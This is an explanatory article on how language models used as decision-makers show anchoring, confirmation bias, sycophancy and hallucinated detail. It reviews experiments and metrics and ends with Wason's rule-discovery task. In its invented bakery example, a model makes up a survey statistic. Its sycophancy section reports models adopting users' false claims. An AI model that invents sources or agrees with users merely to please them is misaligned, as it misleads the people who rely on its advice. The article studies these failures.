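# Confirmation bias, anchoring and hallucinated detail in language models that make decisions

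## What do confirmation bias, anchoring and hallucinated detail mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People now ask these programs to recommend prices, diagnoses, hires and plans, and sometimes let them act on the result. A model is a *decision-maker* when someone relies on its judgment, recommendation or action. Three failures recur in experiments on these models. *Confirmation bias* is favouring evidence for a belief already held or presupposed. *Anchoring* is shifting a judgment toward a value or answer encountered earlier by more than the information it provides justifies. A *hallucinated detail* is a specific name, number, date, quotation, source or event that the model states without any basis.

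An invented example shows all three. A bakery owner who wants a used deck oven asks a model: "The seller is asking €30,000. Since this make is so reliable, what should I offer?" Comparable ovens sell for about €18,000, but the model recommends €27,000. It gives four reasons to trust the make and none to doubt it, and cites a 2021 survey by a European bakers' federation which found that 94% of these ovens still ran after fifteen years. The offer is close to the asking price, which suggests anchoring. The reasons all support the owner's assumption that the make is reliable, which suggests confirmation bias. The survey is a hallucinated detail; it doesn't exist, but it makes the recommendation look researched.

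### How a model writes

Software first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the sequence so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. If *x* is the prompt and *y₁, y₂, … yₙ* are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

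P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Everything to the right of each bar can affect the next token. The €30,000 is there at every step, whether or not it is relevant to the oven's value. Once the model has written "€27,000", that figure is there too, and the model conditions on it when writing every sentence that justifies it. A value or answer that appears before a judgment is an *anchor*, and one that the model wrote itself is a *self-generated anchor*.

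No step in the loop checks the model's output against the world. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) say that a factual answer depends on the knowledge in the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) and the information in its context. A search tool can add text to the context, but the model still writes "94%" by the same procedure as "the".

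Pretraining adjusts a language model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a vast body of mostly human writing. In *post-training*, developers then train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, and commonly on people's choices between competing responses, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) think human biases probably enter the model through pretraining and both kinds of post-training.

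Picking the next token is called *sampling*, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Above zero, it picks at random but favours more probable tokens, so the baker could get €27,000 on one run and €22,000 on the next. Because answers can vary like this, experimenters repeat their prompts. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, for example, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) sent each of 160 prompts ten times to every model they tested.

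Many recent models also write a *reasoning trace*, the text a model produces while working toward its final answer. The loop generates the trace as more tokens, and the final answer depends on them just as it depends on the prompt. Different draws can produce different traces and, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes, different traces lead to different answers.

### The human experiments behind the names

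Tversky and Kahneman (1974) named anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who saw a 10 and 45% among those who saw a 65. The number affected their estimates even though they could see that it came from a wheel, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

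The same article describes a human counterpart of the self-generated anchor. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the factors in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people work out the first few steps and then adjust too little from that partial result.

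The usual reference for confirmation bias is Nickerson (1998), *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychological evidence. He defined it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". The term covers only unwitting selectivity, so it excludes a lawyer who deliberately selects evidence to build a client's case. Nickerson also distinguished a motivated form, in which people protect a belief they care about, from an unmotivated form, in which they look mainly for support even though they have nothing at stake. The unmotivated form is easier to apply to a language model because it doesn't require a wish to be right.

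### Whose belief does the model confirm?

Papers on language models use "confirmation bias" for two different things, and the difference lies in where the belief comes from.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests confirmation bias toward a belief of the model's own. In a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's rule-discovery task, the model guesses a hidden rule about number triples and chooses which triples to try next. Confirmation bias here means choosing triples that fit the current guess over triples that could show it is wrong. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for revising conclusions, also starts from a belief of the model's own but tests a later stage, when the model has committed to a conclusion in one turn and receives contrary evidence in the next. In this case, the bias is giving that evidence less weight than its logic deserves.

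Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, define confirmation bias as a model's systematic tendency to amplify what a prompt presupposes, even when the presupposition is false. They define it by behaviour because models lack beliefs in the human sense. In their example, a user asks whether science has shown small doses of the flavour enhancer MSG to be harmful, and a balanced answer reports the consensus that MSG is safe. If the user instead asks which proven health risks MSG causes, the model is more likely to list alleged harms.

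Three small open models gave free-form answers to questions about common misconceptions, worded either neutrally or in a way that presupposed a falsehood. The loaded wording lowered accuracy for two of them, from 64.2% to 58.9% for Mistral 7B and from 27.0% to 20.0% for Phi-3-mini. Llama 3.1 8B did not drop (48.8% and 49.1%). When the models only had to pick between two given options, the loaded wording moved accuracy by about one point or less, so the effect depended heavily on whether the model had to compose the answer itself. All three models are far weaker than the ones people consult today.

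The baker's question triggers this prompt-ratifying kind, because "since this make is so reliable" came from the baker. The other kind would occur if the model guessed that the seller was desperate for cash and then suggested only questions whose answers would fit that guess. A model could avoid one of these errors and commit the other. Ratifying a presupposition also differs from the bias Nickerson described, in which people weigh evidence about a belief of their own. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares it to the Moses illusion, which is a closer human parallel. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the Ark, many people answer two without noticing that it was Noah who took them.

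### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with the user's stated view because the user holds it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment although the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Other researchers define sycophancy differently, and one team renamed its subject from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two versions of the same preprint, according to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025).

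The word "because" in the definition separates sycophancy from confirmation bias toward a prompt. One of Kim and Torr's loaded questions asks which Chinese province fortune cookies came from. A model that names a province has accepted the presupposition that they came from China, but no user has stated an opinion. If the user adds "I'm sure they're Chinese", sycophancy becomes a possible explanation. But the added sentence is also part of the context, and it might have changed the answer no matter who said it.

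Researchers isolate the user's influence by keeping a claim the same and changing who makes it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for a probability three times: with the evidence alone, with an unnamed third party predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. The user's effect is any extra shift in the third version compared with the second. Shapira and colleagues made a similar comparison on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, using multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. A false claim swayed the models more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. An apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or a reference work, swayed them far more often than the user did. It made little difference whether the models were told that the user or only a private grader would see the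 answer.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that much apparent sycophancy is a general tendency to adopt whatever the context asserts. The result on credible sources supports this conclusion well. The private-grader result is weaker support, because a model that post-training rewarded for agreeing might keep agreeing even when the prompt says the user is no longer present. It is also uncertain how strongly post-training rewards agreement. In three collections of human preference judgments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred response was the more agreeable one only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often widest where agreement was appropriate.

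Some experiments don't separate confirmation bias from sycophancy. For example, Adas and colleagues report a "confirmation bias effect", but their prompts open with "I personally believe", so their measure also includes sycophancy.

### Two ways to hallucinate

"Hallucination" covers two errors that call for different checks. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) defend distinguishing them by what the output fails to match. An *intrinsic* hallucination conflicts with the text the model was given. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the regulator rejected it. Anyone with the article can catch this error. An *extrinsic* hallucination has no support in the training data, and the prompt neither supports nor refutes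 it. Bang and colleagues give the example of a request about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. The model praises its unique collection of novels, and a reader would have to look beyond the prompt to check that answer.

Both errors are distinct from factual inaccuracy. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model reads it and answers "Paris", the answer is true but hallucinated relative to the document. A model whose training data stop in 2023 may name Tokyo as the latest host, which is out of date but consistent with its training data. Other researchers count factual errors as hallucinations, so hallucination rates from different benchmarks often measure different things.

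The bakers' survey is an extrinsic hallucination, as are most hallucinated details that matter in decisions. In these cases, the model has no information and fills the gap with a precise item, for statistical reasons that stem from its training. A detail is hallucinated if the model had no basis for it, so an invented 94% would still count even if a real survey later produced that figure. This definition is hard to apply strictly because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by asking models about Wikipedia articles, which most leading models have presumably seen, and about things the researchers made up.

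### When is an output biased?

A strange answer such as €27,000 does not prove a bias, because it might come from ignorance of the oven market or from an unlucky sample. The standard test is to give the model two prompts that differ only in something that should not matter, and see whether the answers differ systematically. Malberg and colleagues built 30,000 such pairs, covering 30 biases, and ran them on 20 models. In one anchoring pair, a marketing manager at a telecommunications company must decide what share of a budget to spend on promoting a service. The control version asks only for the share, in steps from 0% to 100%. The treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. Nobody knows the correct share, but the test does not need it. If answers across many scenarios are higher with the 87 than without it, the 87 caused the increase.

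Adas and colleagues apply the same idea to beliefs. They pair each statement with its negation and each question with its opposite, so a model that ignores the user's stated belief and always answers yes or no matches that belief exactly half the time. A match rate above 0.5 indicates that the model leans toward the user's belief. Hedged answers count in the total but never as a match, so a model that hedges often can lean toward the user and still score below 0.5.

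Everything hangs on the words "should not matter". The wheel of fortune qualifies, because a random number carries no information about the United Nations. The seller's asking price is different: sellers of good ovens tend to ask for more, so a sensible buyer moves a little toward it. Following an informative hint is no error, and the question is how far to follow it. Atwell and colleagues use Bayes' rule as the yardstick. For a claim X and a piece of evidence E,

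P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [ P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X)) ]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model first estimates a 30% chance that the oven is worth more than €20,000. It also estimates that sellers ask €30,000 for 60% of ovens worth more than €20,000 and for 30% of ovens worth less. The asking price then justifies a rise to about 46%. If the model jumps to 80%, the excess is anchoring. If the number comes from a wheel instead, P(E | X) and P(E | not X) are equal, so the estimate should stay at 30% and any change is bias. Atwell and colleagues take every input from the model's own stated estimates, so the method works even where no correct answer exists. However, it measures only coherence, so a model that consistently overrates asking prices would pass.

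A model can score low on a bias test because it judges suggestions well or because it ignores even useful ones, and only a second test with a useful hint can distinguish the two. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a more credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. For half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion would have corrected it, so Opus's lower rates do not necessarily show better judgment.

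Two of the failures require a different kind of evidence. A model's own hypothesis has no neutral version to swap in, so Jhaveri and colleagues count how many tests of each kind the model proposes. To identify a hallucinated detail, someone has to look for its source.

### The objection to human terms

These terms all come from the study of people, and some researchers think they are misleading when applied to models. *Deflating Deflationism* gives the standard definition of a cognitive bias as a systematic departure from norms of rationality in human judgment, and concedes that applying it to a model may beg the question against those who deny that models have cognition. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles for *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, and argue that human terms, though often useful, bring assumptions that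 narrow what researchers try. One such assumption is that tests designed for people, such as the wheel of fortune and Wason's task, are the right tests for models.

Researchers usually keep these terms but use them only to describe behaviour. *CogBias* (2026), a benchmark of four families of bias, uses "cognitive bias" for behaviour that functionally resembles the human kind and makes no claim about the underlying process. It holds that the causes are fundamentally different, with model biases coming from statistical correlations in training data and human biases from heuristics shaped by evolution and limited mental resources. Atwell and colleagues similarly treat a model's stated probabilities as "behavioral commitments" that one can check for consistency, whatever process produced them.

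That reply is good enough for measurement, because we can measure a difference in outputs between a control and a treatment prompt under any theory of what a model is. But giving a model's bias a human name doesn't show that it has the human cause. Tversky and Kahneman's students stopped multiplying because they ran out of time, and their result doesn't show that a model drawn toward €30,000 started there and adjusted too little. Remedies from psychology also have to be tested on models. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two and ran experiments on eleven models to find out whether they worked.

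## How far does a number in the prompt pull a model's estimate?

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) adapts psychologists' two standard ways of anchoring people into tests for language models. Its dataset, SynAnchors, contains 100 questions about quantities that models are unlikely to have memorised, such as how far the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 drafted candidate questions, and human annotators filtered them and looked up the true values.

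In sixty of the questions, the model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number, then gives its own estimate in the next turn. One question asks how many billion cubic metres of water avocado growers use worldwide in a year. The true value is 6.9, and the model first compares the answer with either 3.65 or 10.85. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment used the same sequence, but here the prompt doesn't explain where the number came from.

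The other forty questions use an irrelevant number and no comparison. The prompt might mention that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then ask for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. Huang and colleagues generally sampled 100 answers to each version of each question.

### The Anchor Index

For the comparison questions, Huang and colleagues used a measure from human research:

Anchor Index = | median(high) − median(low) | / | anchor(high) − anchor(low) |

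The index is the gap between the median estimates after the high and low anchors, divided by the gap between the anchors. As an invented example, suppose you ask a model in 100 runs whether a used deck oven sells for more or less than €30,000, and in another 100 runs whether it sells for more or less than €10,000. If the median estimates are €21,000 and €15,000, the index is 6,000 / 20,000 = 0.3. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors.

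In human experiments the index is usually around 0.4 to 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if its index was above 0.4 and the gap was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Their percentages therefore leave out many weaker shifts, such as the one in the oven example.

The index doesn't measure direction. If the two medians in the oven example swapped places, it would still be 0.3, even though the estimates had moved away from the anchors. It also doesn't include a control estimate made without an anchor, so it can't show which of the two anchors moved the estimates more.

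### Results by model

| Model | Anchor Index | Anchored, comparison | Anchored, irrelevant number | Anchored, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6% | 36.8% | 46.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5% | 45.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 35.0% | 40.0% |
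| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (with reasoning) | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B (with reasoning) | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to 61%, but the top figure, for Qwen2.5-0.5B, is unreliable. The model often failed to give a usable number, and Huang and colleagues dropped questions with too few usable answers. Its percentages add up only if two of its sixty comparison questions were kept. The figures for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are more informative about systems people relied on, although newer models have since replaced both.

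Six of the eleven models had an average index within or above the human range. GPT-4o and both reasoning models were below it. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from different questions.

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had the lowest totals, and both wrote reasoning traces before answering. They are also far larger than the small open models in the table, so size may explain part of the difference, and DeepSeek-R1 had helped draft the questions. Huang and colleagues found fewer mentions of the anchor in DeepSeek-R1's traces on questions where anchoring was mild. They suggest that other information in the trace dilutes the anchor, but the same pattern would appear if the model could already estimate those answers well without it.

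### Why relative error overstates anchoring

The irrelevant-number questions need a different measure, because each prompt has only one anchor. Huang and colleagues paired answers given with the stray number and answers given without it, and computed

relative error = mean of | answer with anchor − answer without | / answer without

A question counted as anchored if this error was above 0.2 and a paired test gave p < 0.05. The measure counts movement in any direction, including away from the anchor, and it also picks up sampling noise. For example, a hypothetical model unaffected by slot machines might output 8 kg for a pelican's weight half the time and 12 kg the other half. The four equally likely pairs of answers give errors of 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0. Their average is 0.21, which is above the size threshold even though there is no anchoring.

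Noise alone would still pass the significance test only about 1 time in 20, so it rarely makes a question count. But when answers vary this much, any small consistent shift will count as a large one. Huang and colleagues removed the most extreme 15% of answers at each end, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Their control prompt also has no extra sentence, so some of the movement could come from the mention of a slot machine rather than from the number 114.

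### What Huang and colleagues tried against anchoring

They tested seven remedies on two small models. The table gives the share of all questions that still counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Ask the model to think cautiously | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Supply background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| Ask it to rethink its answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
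| Fine-tune on unanchored conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
| DoLa, contrasting a lower layer | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| DoLa, contrasting a higher layer | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| Anti-DP | 24.7% | 40.8% |

DoLa picks tokens by contrasting the model's prediction at an early stage of its computation with its final one. Anti-DP (short for "anti-dual-process") is a prompt that tells the model to set its own criteria before accepting any reference value. The model then reasons for up to 128 tokens and answers again. Anti-DP produced the only large improvement, which came from the comparison questions, where the anchored share fell from 38.3% to 19.0% for Llama and from 43.3% to 34.5% for Qwen. On the irrelevant-number questions, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen.

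Every remedy except fine-tuning raised Llama's share on the irrelevant-number questions. Supplying background knowledge raised it to 62.2%. One possible reason is that extra text makes the answers more variable, which relative error counts as anchoring. The background could also introduce new anchors, since in one example it includes the UK's household count, about 27.8 million. The table probably understates the effect of fine-tuning, because the questions used for training kept their original scores in the total.

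### Following the number through the layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In every layer, *attention* moves information between tokens, and a *feed-forward block* transforms the information at each token. The intermediate numbers are called *activations*. *Activation patching* finds out which of them matter by running the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
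2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to chosen tokens, such as the anchor, which changes the model's prediction.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved activation, at one token in one layer.

If the prediction moves back toward the clean one, that activation carried information that the model used. Huang and colleagues measured the recovery with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P ‖ Q), which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ:

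recovery = D(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − D(P_clean ‖ P_restored)

Huang and colleagues did this for ten anchored questions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the comparison questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the prediction, but only in layers before the middle of the model. The subject of the question mattered at least as much as the anchor, and the model's own first answer of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered. They concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens early, while the model is still assembling tokens into larger units of meaning.

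Ten questions and one small model are weak evidence for a general claim. The method also makes it hard to isolate anchoring, because adding noise to the anchor shows where the model uses the number, and the model would also use it for the legitimate task of answering "higher or lower?"

### Matched controls

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) took 100 questions from OpAQ, a collection of human anchoring studies, and gave each one nine possible answers. In one example, the correct answer is 27 days, and the options include a low anchor of 15 and a high anchor of 49. A sentence about a slot machine comes before the question. In the anchored prompt, the machine shows 15 or 49. In the control prompt, a string of Xs of the same token length replaces the number. The two prompts differ only in the number, which removes the uncertainty about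 the extra sentence in SynAnchors.

Owusu and colleagues also avoided sampling noise, because they read the model's probability for each option directly. They averaged over 20 random orderings of the options and calculated the expected value, which is the sum of each candidate value times its probability. The shift is the change in expected value as a fraction of the range of options:

shift = (expected value with anchor − expected value in control) / (highest option − lowest option)

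| Model | Shift, low anchor | Shift, high anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.112 | +0.134 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.141 | +0.202 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.035 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.063 | +0.023 |

On average, low anchors lowered all four models' estimates and high anchors raised them. In the example with 15 and 49 days, a shift of +0.202 would add about seven days to the estimate, while a shift of +0.023 would add less than one day.

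These figures depend on the answer format. When Owusu and colleagues offered only two options, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved toward both anchors on 2% of questions, compared with 66% when they offered nine. The anchor is also always one of the options, so a tendency to choose a number that already appeared in the prompt would look like anchoring.

### What instruction tuning changed

The "Instruct" models were post-trained to follow instructions, and the other two were only pretrained. The Qwen Instruct model's estimates shifted more toward both low and high anchors than those of the pretrained Qwen model. The Llama Instruct model's estimates shifted more toward low anchors but less toward high anchors than those of the pretrained Llama model.

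In all four comparisons, the instruction-tuned model moved toward the anchor less consistently than the base model. With low anchors, the base Qwen model did so on 98 of 100 questions and the tuned one on 75. For Llama with high anchors, the count fell from 87 to 65. But the number in the prompt changed the tuned models' answer probabilities more overall. Owusu and colleagues measured the total change in these probabilities, regardless of direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama with high anchors, it rose from 0.097 to 0.160, although the shift toward the anchor fell by almost half. Anyone using total change to measure anchoring would therefore wrongly conclude that tuning had increased it in Llama.

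### Finding the circuit

*Circuit localization* treats a model as a network of components joined by connections, and looks for a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour. Owusu and colleagues first reduced anchoring to one number. Before a model's scores become probabilities they are called *logits*, and the measure compares two of them:

m = logit(correct answer) − logit(anchor answer)

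A lower m means that the anchor answer has become more competitive. Patching millions of connections one at a time would take far too long, so they estimated each connection's effect from how much it changed between the two prompts and how sensitive m was to that change. They then kept the highest-ranked connections at their values from the control prompt and set everything else to its values from the anchored prompt. If C is the set that they kept, its *faithfulness* is

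f = (m with C kept − m fully anchored) / (m in control − m fully anchored)

Suppose m is 4 in the control prompt, 1 in the anchored prompt and 3.4 with the circuit kept. Keeping the circuit recovers 2.4 of the 3-point difference, so f = 0.8.

Keeping only the top-ranked 5% of connections gave an f between 0.41 and just above 1 across the four models and two kinds of anchor, while random sets of the same size recovered almost nothing. Ranking connections worked much better than ranking components. This suggests that anchoring depends on how information moves through the model, so a developer probably couldn't remove it by switching off a few biased components.

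Within each model, low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their top connections, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked nearly as well for the other. The base and tuned versions of a model shared almost as many connections, but their circuits didn't always transfer. When tested on low anchors in the base Qwen model, that model's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92, while the circuit from its tuned version had 0.29. A repair designed for the base model might therefore stop working after post-training.

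### Early layers or late layers?

In both Llama models, the important connections began mostly in the earlier layers and became much less important after the middle of the network. In both Qwen models, they were more common in the middle and later layers. Huang and colleagues had traced only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the four models here, and the two experiments agree about it. Given the Qwen results, "anchoring is shallow" may be true of the Llama models but not of language models in general. Neither experiment examined the inside of a model with more than eight billion parameters, and developers of leading commercial models rarely give outsiders the access needed to do so.

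### Confidence protects more than accuracy

*Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) reports that models with low confidence were susceptible to anchors even when they were accurate. Models could resist an anchor when they were confident, even if they were wrong.

The way logits become probabilities offers a possible explanation. Consider only two options, the answer that the model currently favours and the anchor. If the favoured answer leads by m logits, the probability of the anchor is 1 / (1 + eᵐ). In Qwen2.5-7B, low anchors reduced the correct answer's lead by 1.28 logits on average. Take that as the size of the push:

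| Lead before the anchor | Probability of anchor before | Probability of anchor after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 logits (confident) | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 logits (unsure) | 38% | 69% |

In this calculation, the same push barely moves a confident model but changes an unsure model's answer, whether or not the favoured answer is true. This is only an illustration, since the push could also be weaker in confident models. If it is right, a model that answers correctly in testing might still be easy to move, and this would not be visible in its accuracy score. By this reasoning, the bakery owner's question is risky because a model has little basis for a confident estimate of what one used oven is worth.

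### Probabilities for every answer

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, repeated the wheel-of-fortune experiment on six small, older models: Llama-2-7B, Phi-2, Gemma-2B, GPT-Neo-125M, GPT-2 and Falcon-RW-1B. He calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rather than sampling answers, and took the expected value, once with an anchor of 10 and once with 65. The totals cover five questions similar to the original one about African countries, such as the share of UN members that are Asian. He left the original out of the totals because the experiment might have been in the models' training data.

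The expected value usually rose with the higher anchor. The median shift across models was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 points for Tversky and Kahneman's subjects. Dividing each shift by the 55 points between the anchors, 10 and 65, gives 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for the humans. The human figure comes from a single question, so Valencia-Clavijo offers it as context, not as a measure of whether models or humans are more susceptible. The expected value still mostly rose with the higher anchor when he used other pairs of numbers 55 points apart.

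He also measured how much the anchor contributed to the models' probabilities. He divided each prompt into four parts: the scene, the comparison question, the estimation question and the anchor. The other three parts can be present or absent in eight combinations. For each combination, he calculated how much adding the anchor changed the log-probability of an answer, then averaged the eight changes. This average is a *Banzhaf value*, which was first developed to measure voting power.

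The contribution and the shift often did not match. In GPT-Neo-125M, a higher anchor usually raised the expected value while the anchor's average contribution fell. The two can differ because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contribution over all 101 answers. That average rises if the anchor makes every percentage more likely, including those far from the anchor, but such a change would not move the expected value. The shift in expected value is therefore the better evidence of anchoring, and his attribution scores do little to explain why it happens.

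### Is the anchor a useful hint?

People who ask whether something is more or less than 2,500 usually have a reason for choosing that number, so a model that moves toward it may be making a sensible inference. Moving toward the number would often be right in SynAnchors, where the anchors for the comparison questions lie between half and twice the true value. A model whose own guess was far off would improve by moving toward either anchor.

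This objection weakens the comparison results somewhat. If the models were treating the numbers as hints, their estimates should move less when the number is obviously irrelevant to the question. The larger models' estimates did: GPT-4o's anchored share fell from 36.7% to 12.8%, and Qwen3-235B's from 33.3% to 5.0%. The two designs use different thresholds, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but treating the numbers as hints could explain much of the anchoring that Huang and colleagues found in these models.

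Useful information in the number can't explain the results for the smaller models. Owusu and colleagues changed only a slot machine's number in the prompt, and all four models' estimates still shifted toward it, though that number carries no information about how many days something takes.

### Tests on 2026 models

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested the hint objection on newer models by keeping the number the same and changing its source. His 50 questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors, have anchors at 1.5 times the true value and at the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and another to a reliable reference source. Jhang used a logarithmic form of the Anchor Index, which keeps the sign:

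index = [ln(estimate, high) − ln(estimate, low)] / [ln(anchor, high) − ln(anchor, low)]

When the number was random, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.039, so its estimates were only about 3% higher after the high anchor than after the low one. Qwen3-8B, running without a reasoning trace, had an index of 0.946, so it was nearly repeating whatever number it had seen. Its high-anchor estimates were more than double its low-anchor estimates. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced Qwen3-8B's index to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.197.

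Jhang found no statistically reliable pull from the random numbers on Claude Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b in his planned test, though this doesn't show that there is none. He dropped the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because the models could already answer too many of the questions correctly in a trial run. The same problem affects the version with the reliable source, where the numbers were wrong by a factor of 1.5. A model that could already give the true value was right to ignore them, so ignoring them doesn't show how it would treat a good source when it was unsure.

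The newer models therefore look resistant to numbers that the prompt openly describes as random, at least on factual questions. Results on earlier models were less uniform. Jhang cites one experiment in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or told them to ignore the number. For his own study, he removed 19 SynAnchors questions that have no factual answer, including some about bargaining and compensation, and those are closest to the decisions that people bring to a model.

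Evidence on prices comes mostly from older models. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* reports an anchoring index of 13.12% for GPT-4o and 5.67% for GPT-4.5 in a pricing scenario tested in 2025, while the other models gave the same price whatever the anchor. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* that anchors also influence models in price negotiations. The timing of a suggested price can matter too. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) reports that Claude often dropped its own recommendation for the suggested price after a single "Are you sure?"

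## Do models look for evidence against their own hypotheses?

Psychologists have a standard test of whether people look for evidence that could prove them wrong. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. They announced a rule once they felt highly confident. The true rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

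Wason published the record of one first-year student, aged 19:

| Triple or announcement | Her reason | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Fits |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order | Fits |
| 20, 22, 24 | Same reason | Fits |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added each time | Fits |
| **Announces: add two each time** | | **Wrong** |
| 2, 6, 10 | Middle number is the average of the others | Fits |
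| 1, 50, 99 | Same reason | Fits |
| **Announces: the middle number is the average** | | **Wrong** |
| 3, 10, 17 | Seven added each time | Fits |
| 0, 3, 6 | Three added each time | Fits |
| **Announces: neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount** | | **Wrong** |
| 12, 8, 4 | Same number subtracted each time | Doesn't fit |
| **Announces: add the same number each time** | | **Wrong** |
| 1, 4, 9 | Any three numbers in order | Fits |
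| **Announces: any three numbers in order** | | **Right** |

Her first four triples all went up by two. Any triple that goes up by two is also increasing, so the answer was bound to be yes, and more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the broader rule. She needed a triple that didn't fit her guess, such as 2, 6, 10, but she tried that one only after Wason had told her the guess was wrong. Her next three guesses all described equal steps in different words, and only then did she try a triple with unequal steps, 1, 4, 9.

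A *compatible test* fits the tester's current hypothesis, and an *incompatible test* contradicts it. In this game, a hypothesis that is too narrow can be ruled out only when an incompatible test gets a yes. For example, the triple 6, 4, 2 contradicts the hypothesis "add two each time", but it also breaks the true rule, so the answer is no and the hypothesis isn't ruled out.

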